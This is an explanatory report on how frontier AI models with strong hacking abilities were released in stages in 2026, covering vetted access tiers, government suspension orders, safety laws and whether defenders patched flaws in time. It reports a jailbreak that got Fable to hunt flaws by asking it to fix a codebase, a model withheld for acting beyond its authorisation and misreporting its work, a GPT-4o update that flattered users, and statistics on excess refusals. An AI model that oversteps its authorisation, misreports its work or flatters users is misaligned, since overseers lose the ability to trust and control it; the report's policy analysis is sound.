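The public version has become less restrictive too. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic claims the safeguards are just as robust, according to Help Net Security. If that is right, many of the earlier blocks did not improve safety. Outsiders cannot easily check the claim, because they cannot tell from the number of blocked requests how many dangerous ones got through.

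### GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's access tiers

OpenAI began by giving users different levels of permission. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates these with a request to write a working exploit for a published flaw, to check that a fix works. GPT-5.5 refused the request from an ordinary user. For a verified defender, it wrote the exploit and a demonstration server to try it on, but refused to attack a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group of defenders, carried out the attack on a test machine. OpenAI had trained this version mainly to refuse less often and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

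In August OpenAI reorganised its scheme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue removes the software that screens requests before they reach the model, but the model's own training still leads it to refuse some of them. Red gives access to models with different training. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how many advanced requests, such as those for chains of exploits or ways around a login, were completed under each kind of access. GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's main model, completed 1.5% with ordinary access and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available under Red, completed 95.0%.

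| Tier | Who may apply | What applicants must show | Work it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business registration, and basic account security | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Evidence of professional security testing, background checks on staff | Writing exploits and attacking systems with the owner's permission |
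| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Authority to test critical systems, and tasks that Red Team Access blocks | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity, account security and legal statements about use | Finding flaws, analysing malware, checking patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations | The same, and authorised work that needs this tier | Advanced flaw research and exploit testing with specialised models |

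GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next main model, combined a delay with selective access. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working exploits for them without human help. OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model broadly two days later.

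OpenAI had spent the intervening weeks on safeguards. It says Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. The company also monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever a customer has it use tools. The Critical rating delayed the release by about four weeks and led OpenAI to limit Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of "alpha testers".

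On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers of Daybreak Red. The model is a version of Astra trained for security research and is also rated Critical. CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster, reports that all approved Red customers would receive it over the following weeks and could use the older GPT-5.6-Cyber from 5 November. OpenAI was now staging a release even among customers it had already vetted. It had also added new checks, and by default it accepts API requests only from networks it has approved.

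Unlike GPT-5.5-Cyber, GPT-6 Cyber is more capable as well as more permissive. The Vanguard USA, citing the news site CyberScoop, quotes OpenAI as saying that it outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request". Someone who jailbreaks Astra therefore still lacks the skills that OpenAI trained only into GPT-6 Cyber. Fable and Mythos, by contrast, are the same model, so anyone who fully defeats Fable's safeguards has roughly what the vetted customers have. A successful jailbreak of Astra would still be serious, because Astra itself is rated Critical.

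### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its main model, because it was not satisfied with how well the model stayed within its scope and authorisation or how it reported its work to users. Vetting users would not have helped. A bank with an excellent security record could give such a model a legitimate task and find that it had changed files nobody had asked it to touch.

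OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, nearly two months after scrapping the earlier update. Bloomberg (2026) reports the company's claims that the new model follows directions more closely in documents and spreadsheets, and that it beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work. The report does not include any measurement of how well GPT-6.2 stays within its authorisation. The episode is good evidence that a company in fierce competition will sometimes cancel a release over a fault it found itself, but weaker evidence that the delay fixed the fault, because OpenAI set the standard and decided when the new model met it.

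Bloomberg also notes that the release came days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. The timing doesn't show that OpenAI hurried, but competitors keep selling their models while a company withholds its own. Holding back for two months is much easier than holding back indefinitely, which a company would have to do if its model kept failing.

### The small defender's complaint

Vetted access favours organisations that a provider has heard of. Axios reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. It argued that Anthropic and OpenAI now helped to decide which security firms could compete, because a firm's advantage had come to depend on access to models as well as on talent and data. A small hospital with valuable records and perhaps one overworked technician is unlikely to get a place on a list of 200.

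Small defenders can benefit without being members. When OpenBSD's maintainers fix a flaw, everyone who runs it benefits, whoever found the flaw. This helps with widely shared software but does little for a hospital's own misconfigured network. Providers have also extended access beyond hand-picked lists. Anthropic's lowest tier accepts individuals, and its business customers can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a code-scanning product, without joining the programme. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that in August the company created a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and providers of essential services with limited resources.

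The lower tiers are weaker, so money and a simple application form do not settle the complaint. The Vanguard USA relays a TechCrunch report that some security researchers feel the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI's own tests give them some support. In a test of remote exploitation, Astra refused every task under Daybreak Blue, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95%, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). However, such tests consist of the most dangerous requests, so they are weak evidence of how often Blue obstructs ordinary defensive work like reading logs or checking a patch. Whether attackers really are better equipped depends on how good the best open-weight models are, and the complaint will become stronger as those models improve.

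### Leaks from vetted access

Vetting can also fail to contain the capability. An employee may misuse an account or sell access to it, or a criminal may steal it. The risk grows as more people join, and thousands of security professionals now take part in Daybreak. A customer might also build a product that gives unvetted people the model's abilities.

The providers' rules address most of these routes. OpenAI requires individual members to use hardware security keys, physical devices that a criminal cannot steal by tricking someone into typing a password. Anthropic requires background checks for its two upper tiers and separate approval before organisations use their access to serve clients. It does not yet approve products that let the client send instructions directly to the model. Anthropic normally keeps records of members' use to look for misuse, though organisations with an existing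 exemption can avoid this for internal work. The provider can end anyone's access at any time.

These measures make a leak less likely and shorter, which is an advantage over publishing weights, but they cannot recover an exploit that someone has already copied. They also don't help if a thief takes the model's weights from the provider, or if a competitor trains a model on its outputs. Anthropic and OpenAI both report attempts to copy their models by training on outputs. Vetting therefore delays the spread of a capability, and defenders should plan for the delay to end.

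### What a small group can teach

Advocates of early release object that a limited group learns less about a model than the public would. Security professionals will test it on security but are unlikely to discover how it affects schoolwork or what lonely people ask it. Their institutions may also be the ones that least need time to adapt.

A few specialists can reveal more about a specific danger than millions of ordinary users can. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed only 57.3% of OpenAI's advanced security requests, and researchers complained of persistent refusals, which OpenAI says it addressed in the next version. Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment, tested OpenAI's specialised models in a mock power plant. GPT-6 Cyber found two previously unknown flaws in software for managing the equipment that trips circuit breakers, and OpenAI adjusted the model's safeguards after the tests.

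A small group reveals less about how often safeguards interfere with harmless work. Anthropic's figures on blocked requests came from its chat, coding and office products, where people do many things besides security. Paired releases partly avoid the choice between specialists and the public, because specialists can study the dangerous abilities while everyone else uses the same model with most of them blocked. But the public still gets no experience of the blocked abilities, which may be the ones institutions most need to prepare for.

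### Scarcity as marketing

Calling a model too dangerous to sell is good advertising for it. Axios observed that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI make money from their models' alarming hacking abilities while keeping those abilities away from criminals, at a time when both companies were considering a stock market listing. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI regards sales for cyber defence as a critical revenue stream. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* points out that there has been little independent verification of GPT-6 Cyber's abilities. In 2019, some people likewise suspected that OpenAI was holding back GPT-2 for publicity.

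The best evidence against this suspicion comes from people who maintain the software. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, classified as high severity. Mozilla has begun releasing fixes. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's results in finding flaws. Mozilla works closely with both companies, so it is not a neutral judge, but it has no obvious reason to invent flaws in its own browser. The abilities therefore appear to be real, even if the companies also use them for marketing.

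A restriction can be both profitable and justified, so evidence of a commercial motive does not show that the models should have been open to all. But such a motive is a good reason not to leave the decision entirely to the seller, which currently rates a model's danger, chooses most of the customers and charges them for access. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together private and public organisations might be the best place for large security projects like Glasswing in the medium term.

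## Who decides when a model moves to the next stage

OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to reach more people, under rules that each company wrote and can change. But in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users' access to two models, and asked OpenAI to limit the launch of one of its models to about 20 customers. Nearly everyone involved accepts that some models should reach the public in stages, but they disagree about who should decide when a stage ends and on what evidence.

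### How a company turns a test result into a release

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers a few kinds of dangerous capability, including cyberattacks, and sets two levels for each, High and Critical. Staff test a new model and write up the results. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the model has reached a level and whether the planned safeguards are good enough, then makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board can overrule that decision. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, because it could do serious harm while still inside the company.

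OpenAI can release a model rated Critical, and did so with GPT-6 Astra. The April 2025 text committed OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards and security controls, but it let OpenAI write those standards and judge whether a model met them. Assigning the rating also takes judgement, since someone has to decide how many well-protected systems count as "many" and whether the testers tried hard enough.

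Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy were stricter on paper. They tied each capability threshold to a set of safeguards and committed the company to pause if it could not provide them. Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The current policy relies mainly on publication. Anthropic sets out its safeguard goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and in regular Risk Reports it explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it considers the safeguards sufficient. Anthropic therefore responds to a worrying test result with a written argument, which outsiders can criticise but only the company's leaders can reject.

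A developer's argument for releasing a model can depend heavily on what competitors are selling. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) defended the model partly by arguing that its safeguards made the risks comparable to those of models already in use across the industry. OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided it publicly acknowledges doing so. This reasoning is sound for one company, since holding back prevents little harm if customers can buy the same capability elsewhere. But if every company follows it, the least careful developer sets the standard for the rest.

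### The executive order of 2 June

The US government was already testing unreleased models by agreement. Tom's Hardware reports that in early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to their models (*Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*). The centre had completed more than 40 assessments, but no statute gave it permanent standing.

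After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the White House considered stricter terms than those it eventually adopted. An early draft of an executive order would have made government review mandatory, and a draft that President Trump abandoned in May asked for 90 days' access to frontier models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order he signed on 2 June was voluntary and asked for up to 30 days' access.

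*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, directs several agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses this test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and may work with the government to select the "trusted partners" who get the model next.

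The 30 days end when the company releases the model to those partners, although press reports often describe them as 30 days before public release. If a company gave the government the full 30 days and then limited the model to partners for another month, the public would get it two months after the government did.

The order states that it creates no mandatory licensing or clearance requirement. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed one without authority from an existing or new statute. Agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework, but the Commerce Department used a different power only ten days into that period.

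### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, days after releasing the two models, Anthropic received a letter that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. US export rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export", so the government could apply an export control to foreign employees working in the United States.

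The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known use of US export controls of this kind.

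Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had shown the government a way around Fable's safeguards, which was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were just as capable.

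The government gave Anthropic only verbal evidence, so this is largely one side's account, though it has some outside support. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud backer. He found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

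The two sides also seem to have applied different standards. Anthropic had released Fable expecting some jailbreaks, and aimed to keep them narrow or make them very hard to find. It also monitored for successful ones, and kept customers' data for 30 days to do so. By that standard, one narrow jailbreak is routine. Anthropic argued that if one were enough to justify a recall, no provider could release a new model. This is a good argument against setting the threshold for a recall that low, but it does not settle who should set it. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

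### The GPT-5.6 preview and the return of access

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly. It showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand, and on 26 June, at the government's request, it launched a limited preview instead. Only about 20 customers, whom OpenAI did not name, could use the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks. It also said Sol did not cross the company's own risk threshold, so OpenAI's rules alone would have allowed a release to everyone that day.

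Accounts differ on how much say the government had in choosing customers. The Los Angeles Times describes them as approved by the administration. OpenAI wrote only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". Altman implied that the government had a larger role when he complained about it picking customers.

Anthropic's models came back in stages. TechCentral reports that the government first let some trusted US organisations use Mythos 5 again, which Anthropic announced on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview. Fable, the version with more safeguards, stayed unavailable for longer. On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that the models no longer needed an export licence. Access returned on 1 July.

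DW reports that in a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick said he lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Bove (2026) reports that he also wrote on X that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Neither statement identifies a test that Fable failed on 12 June and passed on 30 June, so another company could learn little from the episode about how to avoid the same order.

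On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 broadly. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats this as de facto government approval. The think tank, which is highly critical of Trump, argues that OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic and could hardly regard the request as optional. OpenAI may have had other reasons to agree, such as hoping for a predictable process for later models. But the voluntary request carried more weight because the government had already shown that it could shut down a product in an evening.

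### What became of the federal framework

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. It would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Officials then met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to discuss it. They announced no agreements afterwards (Campus Technology, 2026, *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*).

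Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that, according to details from that meeting, the framework would exempt lower-cost "open" models. The exemption does little harm while these models are much less capable than the best hosted ones. If they catch up, the government will not be reviewing them even though nobody can withdraw them after release, as a provider can with a hosted model.

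By September a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had read the rules, while most open-source developers had not been shown them. Keeping the test questions secret can be justified, since a developer could train a model to do badly on a published test. That reason does not justify withholding how long a review takes, who makes the decision or how a company can challenge it.

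*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October and that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covered. There has been no public sign of its release since.

In early December the administration announced deadlines under a different arrangement, a voluntary accord it had signed with six companies in September. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These requirements concern how companies monitor their models and don't give the government or the auditor a say in when a model is released.

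### Should the government choose the customers?

Officials defend early access as a way to find threats, such as cyberattacks and military misuse, before a model spreads. The executive order's stated purpose for choosing partners jointly is to "promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". Even David Sacks, an investor and Trump adviser who accused Anthropic of spreading alarm about Mythos, said "there was some truth to it".

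The government has advantages over companies in making this decision. It has classified information about which systems foreign hackers are attacking, and it earns nothing from selling a model. It could also give places to defenders that company-run vetted access programmes tend to miss, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The order directs officials to help these organisations get access to defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

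Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." OpenAI also said that such a process keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad.

Stamos was much harsher about the order against Fable, saying that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry believes that there's any factual basis" for it. He added that if the administration wanted to beat China, this was "about the dumbest thing they could possibly do". His complaint is about one decision and the evidence behind it, and the government could have answered it by testing Fable properly and publishing its reasons.

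Favouritism is harder to guard against. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that a government role in selecting partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict, having sued after the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk in March for refusing to relax its models' limits on autonomous weapons. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that this history made it hard to tell whether safety concerns or hostility had motivated the June order. Conner imagines officials secretly letting the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election while excluding its Democratic counterpart.

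Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who once led Google Brain, thought export controls on Fable were inappropriate. He also criticised Anthropic for making the model less useful to people developing competing language models. In his view, the government and Anthropic had both shown that they could take AI away from people who relied on it.

Most of these objections are compatible with government testing, and even with letting the government add defenders to a company's list. They are much stronger objections to letting officials secretly remove customers from it. Companies also have a conflict of interest when they choose customers, but a customer rejected by one company can usually try another. If the government bars a customer from every leading model, that customer may have no alternative.

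### What the law requires before release

Three laws impose binding duties on AI companies. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

| Law | Before release | Internal use | Power to stop a release |
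|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and, by the day of release, a report on the model with a summary of its risk assessments | The framework must cover it, and the company sends the state regular summaries of the risks | None; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Similar, with a new state office to oversee it | The framework must cover it | None; fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations |
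| EU AI Act | Notify the Commission of the most powerful models, test them and reduce serious risks | Mostly outside the law unless the company also puts the model on the EU market | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

The strictest duties in the California and New York laws apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Neither law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. The New York legislature first passed a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban and followed California's approach. In either state, a company could publish an alarming risk assessment and release the model the same day. It would face fines only if it failed to publish, lied or didn't follow its own framework.

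The state laws cover internal use better than the EU's rules do. SB 53 requires a large developer to assess the danger that a model it uses internally could escape its oversight, which is directly relevant to incidents like the July break-in at Hugging Face. The EU's rules mainly apply once a company places a model on the market. They then also cover risks from the model's development, but a company that kept its best model entirely to itself would largely avoid them. However, the EU is the only one of the three with a clear legal power to take a released model off the market.

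Congress may yet create a similar power. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could block a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and no other federal agency could suspend one. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

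If the evidence against Fable was as thin as Anthropic claims, the June order would have failed this test. The draft is also convenient for Anthropic, because the bar is high and a dangerous model might stay on sale while a hearing takes place. The Center for American Progress would instead let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. That would be faster, but it would give more discretion to the same office that the think tank criticises for its conduct in June.

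Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build new models. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, so their version has a better chance of passing than it had in June, though Trump could still veto it.

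### Taking a model back

A provider can partly reverse a stage by closing an account, blocking one kind of request or limiting the model to vetted customers, or it can switch the model off completely. How precisely it can act depends on what it knows about its users. In June Anthropic could identify accounts but not users' nationalities, so an order aimed at foreigners also cut off Americans.

A model is also easier to withdraw quickly, before users come to rely on it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users excessively. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and few people objected, because the previous version was still available and users had not yet come to rely on the new one. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Many users had grown attached to the older model and protested. OpenAI soon restored it for paying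 customers and did not retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026.

Companies that build agents come to depend on a particular model because they write the agent's instructions around its behavior and test the whole system with it. A replacement may misinterpret an instruction or use a tool differently, so the company has to test everything again. Withdrawing a model to stop attackers may also leave security teams without it while they are still fixing their own software.

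Fable 5 was fairly easy to recall because it had been public for only three days and Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working. Anthropic still objected to the recall of a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". If the recall had come after a year, many more of those people would have built something on the model. When Trump and his defence secretary decided that the government should stop using Anthropic's tools, they planned a six-month phaseout, whereas Anthropic's customers got no notice of the recall on 12 June.

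A recall also affects what customers choose next. Ng thought the events of June had pushed businesses and governments, including US allies, to look for AI that nobody else could switch off, such as open-source models. Training a model near the frontier is difficult, and he was unsure how far they would succeed. The more they succeed, the fewer of the capability's users a later recall will reach.

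## Whether society adapts in the time gained

Early release and vetted access both gain time, but that helps little unless people use it to adapt. The best evidence on whether they adapt comes from cybersecurity, where people can count flaws and patches.

### How people adapt to a capability

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability without changing the capability or who can get it. This excludes training a model to refuse dangerous requests and limiting who can use it. They argue that society needs adaptation as well as these measures because any given capability becomes cheaper to reproduce. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost.

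The framework sorts adaptive measures by where they interrupt the harm. Avoidance makes a harmful act harder or more costly to attempt, defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage when an attempt succeeds.

Suppose a terrorist group wants to use a model to shut down a power grid. Governments can discourage the attempt by agreeing to track and prosecute such groups across borders. The grid's operator can defend it by using AI to find flaws and fix them before the group can exploit them, and by sharing warnings with other operators. If the attack still succeeds, hospitals with backup generators keep running, and engineers who have practised restarting the grid restore power sooner. Of these measures, only finding and fixing flaws depends much on having the best model early; hospitals, for example, can buy generators at any time.

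Bernardi and colleagues also describe a cycle of three steps that society has to keep repeating. A grid operator, for example, first learns from tests of a new model that the model could break into equipment like the operator's own. The operator then compares possible responses, such as replacing old equipment or disconnecting it from the internet, including the cost and disruption of each. Finally, it makes the change and checks whether the model can still get in. Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to carry out this cycle resilience, and they recommend staged release because it leaves more time for the cycle. But society can know about a danger and still be slow to respond. It took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the harm.

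### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the gap between the best models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. She was responding to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that proposed keeping dangerous models away from malicious users indefinitely.

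Toner thinks policy will eventually fail to stop any fixed level of AI capability from spreading, such as the ability to help a novice hack the power grid. Work that requires a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later, so the authorities would have to monitor more and more people, with declining success. She therefore supports delaying the spread of a capability but not trying to prevent it forever.

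A buffer also grows if people forecast a dangerous capability earlier, because they can begin some of the work before anyone has the model. The buffer can therefore be longer than the head start vetted customers get, which begins only when they can use the model.

Toner does not promise that the buffer will be long enough. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or companies that run critical infrastructure might find their systems too hard to overhaul. She also limits the argument to misuse by people and is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

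### Was the head start from Mythos Preview long enough?

A simple test compares the time defenders have with the time they need. Let R be the length of the restricted stage, L the time until outsiders can get a comparable capability elsewhere, and D the time defenders need to find a flaw, fix it and install the fix. All three start on the day defenders get the model. The head start suffices only if

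min(R, L) ≥ D

The defenders' head start depends on the smaller of R and L because attackers will use whichever source becomes available first. Once they have an equally good model from elsewhere, keeping the original restricted no longer extends that head start.

For Claude Mythos Preview, R was 63 days if it ended when Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. But Fable 5 had safeguards against hacking, and Anthropic still vets customers for less restricted versions. If those safeguards have held, R is already about eight months. R was also much shorter for some defenders, because the roughly 150 organisations in the expansion Anthropic announced on 2 June had at most a week before Fable 5 came out.

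L is harder to establish. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how far open-weight models trail by finding the older closed models they match and counting the months between releases. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, from June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, it matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company's network, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis from the research group Epoch AI, Barry puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

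These figures may not apply to Mythos Preview. AISI warned that the lag could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would soon repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. In July AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used a benchmark that measures how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading US models, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

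If hosted competitors count, L was far shorter. AISI found that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview, so L was at most 23 days for anyone who could get past GPT-5.5's safeguards.

Anthropic says that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks on average to patch, but gives no figure for installing the patch. The table assumes installation takes 45 days, because security researchers usually wait about that long after a patch comes out before they publish details of the flaw, so that users have time to update. Assuming also that finding and reporting the flaw take no time, D is 14 + 45 = 59 days. For a slow patch, the table assumes that patching takes the full 90 days researchers customarily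 allow before publishing, which makes D 90 + 45 = 135 days. The table counts a month as 30 days.

| Case | R | L | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick patch, restriction ends with Fable 5 | 63 | 120 (assumed) | 59 (partly assumed) | Enough, by 4 days |
| Slow patch, restriction ends with Fable 5 | 63 | 120 (assumed) | 135 (assumed) | 72 days short |
| Slow patch, Fable's safeguards hold, four-month lag | 240 | 120 (assumed) | 135 (assumed) | 15 days short |
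| Slow patch, Fable's safeguards hold, seven-month lag | 240 | 210 (assumed) | 135 (assumed) | Enough, by 75 days |
| Quick patch, attackers get past GPT-5.5's safeguards | 63 | 23 | 59 (partly assumed) | 36 days short |

In the first row, the assumed installation time decides the result. If users took 50 days to install the patch rather than 45, the head start would be a day too short. In the third and fourth rows, the open-weight lag decides it.

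The two-week average is probably too low as well, because it presumably covers only finished patches. When Anthropic published the average, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws the company had reported to them. A head start can also be long enough to fix some flaws and too short for others, so the test is most useful when applied to the flaws that would do the most damage.

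### How many flaws defenders have fixed

Anthropic publishes running totals of the flaws it has reported in open-source software and how many have been patched. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, quotes the totals from 22 May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches. By 2 November, according to Anthropic (2026), it had reported 5,087 flaws across 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629.

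The patched share doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch almost tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. At the average pace since May, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear this backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. That estimate is rough because maintainers may never patch some flaws, for instance when attackers can't normally reach the faulty code, and Anthropic may miss patches released without an announcement. Anthropic also removed duplicates and some withdrawn reports from its November total.

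People cannot check and fix software flaws as fast as AI models find them. Claude models had produced 37,966 possible flaws by November, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. In May, some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had already asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. A better model would lengthen the queue unless it also did much of the checking and repair.

All of these counts are Anthropic's own. The main outside check is *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a security company that tracks software flaws. It found only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in early September. That increase seems to understate recent progress considerably, because Anthropic's dashboard showed 629 patched flaws by November, up from the 421 VulnCheck had noted in September. The ledger probably lags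 because Anthropic identifies a flaw there only once its disclosure window closes.

VulnCheck's September post counted 18 flaws that had been fixed before Anthropic reported them, which suggests that other people found some of the flaws first. If other researchers can find a flaw while it waits in the queue, attackers may be able to as well. VulnCheck also read a jump in duplicates, to more than 1,600, as a sign of this, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a repeat of one of the company's own findings, so the jump does not show that others found the flaws first.

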